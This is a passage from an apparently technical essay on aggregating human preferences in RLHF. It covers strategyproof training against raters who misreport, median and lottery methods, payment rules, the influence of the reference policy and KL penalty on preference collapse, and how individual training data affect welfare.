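These results show that raters could gain by lying, but not whether they do. A paid rater among thousands has little influence on the outcome and little reason to care about it. Organized groups, large customers and developers have more influence and more reason to care.

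### Training that rewards honesty

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximizes average reward is strategyproof.

In one example for the average, response a is worth 1/2 to each of two raters, and response b is worth 3/4 to the first rater and nothing to the second. If both raters report honestly, training selects a, which has a total of 1. But the first rater can pretend to dislike the feature that the second rater values. This lowers the reported total for a to 1/2, so training selects b. The first rater gains 1/4 and the second loses 1/2. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can eliminate almost all of the welfare that the method could have achieved.

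Requiring strategyproofness can also lower the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average. The proof draws on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can produce a very low average reward when there are many raters and responses.

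One compromise is to estimate each rater's weight on every feature and use the median weights. Someone who already wants longer answers than the median rater can't move the median by claiming to want them even longer. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method assumes the worst case within their margins of error. As each rater provides more comparisons, the possible gain from lying shrinks toward zero. This guarantee holds only if the policy can adjust each feature independently, which is a strong assumption for text.

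The median may also leave a minority with no influence. If 80% of raters have group A's weights, the median weight for every feature is group A's, so the policy always produces P. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof that the method approaches the best average reward relies on the median being close to the mean, which it isn't in a lopsided population like this one.

Another strategyproof method is to pick a rater at random and produce that person's favorite response. Raters have no reason to lie, since their answers matter only when the method picks them. In the running example, this is the same lottery between P and S as sampling policies by their weights, and it gives the population a lower average than always producing P. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match the expected welfare of such a lottery or come arbitrarily close. In the worst case, where a few people care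 intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, the loss compared with maximizing the average is unbounded. In the paper's four datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was limited because preferences didn't have this structure.

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile without abandoning the average as the objective. Sun and colleagues adapt a standard auction rule, which charges each group for the loss its report causes the others. Group B would pay for what group A loses when B's report changes the policy. This could work for hospitals or company departments that share the cost of one model, but it is a poor fit for ordinary raters, whom developers pay for their answers.

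### How optimization changes the result

The policy also depends on the model that training starts from. In the closed-form solution, a response's reference probability has the same effect as adding β · log π_ref(y|x) to its reward, so the reference policy influences the result much as an additional rater's scores would.

Suppose the reference policy produces P 97% of the time and each of the other three responses 1% of the time, and the trainer maximizes the minimum reward for each response with β = 1. Q's minimum is 4 points higher than P's, but P's higher starting probability is equivalent to a reward advantage of log 97, or 4.6 points. The trained policy therefore produces P 56% of the time and Q only 31%, even though P has the lowest minimum of the four. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the reward determines how much a response's probability grows relative to its starting point, not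 which response ends up most likely.

A weaker KL penalty reduces the influence of the reference policy but can cause preference collapse, in which the policy concentrates on a few high-reward responses and majority views become more dominant. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one response and 40% prefer another. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes assigns the first response a reward that is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, higher than the second's. If the reference policy makes both equally likely, the trained policy produces the majority's choice 60% of the time with a KL penalty weight of β = 1. Lowering only β to 0.1 raises this to 98%.

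Collapse is less of a problem for policy-level maxmin. In the running example, its policy remains a mixture of P and Q even as β approaches zero. Maximizing the average leads to a single response unless responses tie.

Developers can also remove the minority's votes before training begins, by keeping only the majority's choice. The reward model is then trained on the same label whether a response won 51% or 99% of the votes. Halpern and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization and Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, among others, as examples of this practice. Both are too old to show how these companies combine conflicting votes now.

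### Which training data help or harm people

Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculate how each part of the training data affects people's welfare. They assume that rewards are linear in known features. For a choice z between two options, let α_z be the difference between the options' features, θ_n the weights that person n puts on those features, and θ̂ the weights that ordinary RLHF learns from everyone. If training gives slightly more weight to person n's answers to z, average welfare changes at a rate of

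[σ(α_z · θ_n) − σ(α_z · θ̂)] × (α_z · h).

The first factor is the difference between how often the person chooses the first option and how often the model does. The second factor is positive if making the model favor that option more would raise average welfare. The vector h, which is the same for all people and choices, summarizes how changes to the model's weights affect welfare when the model is used.

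Ordinary RLHF stops where these effects average to zero across the training data, so some answers can still have positive effects as long as others have negative ones. If the trainer had chosen the data weights to maximize average welfare, every effect would be zero, because otherwise giving more weight to answers with positive effects and less to those with negative ones would raise it further.

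A trainer who knows which rater gave each answer can adjust these weights to learn any weighted average of people's preferences. With anonymous data and equal weights, training can exactly match at most one set of preferences, and changing which questions raters see doesn't let it match any others.

Estimating how one person's participation affects another is harder. Wojtowicz and colleagues repeated this calculation with two random halves of each person's comparisons. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for kidney allocation, where each person had answered hundreds of questions, but only 0.39 for the chatbot responses in Community Alignment, where people averaged 57 comparisons each.
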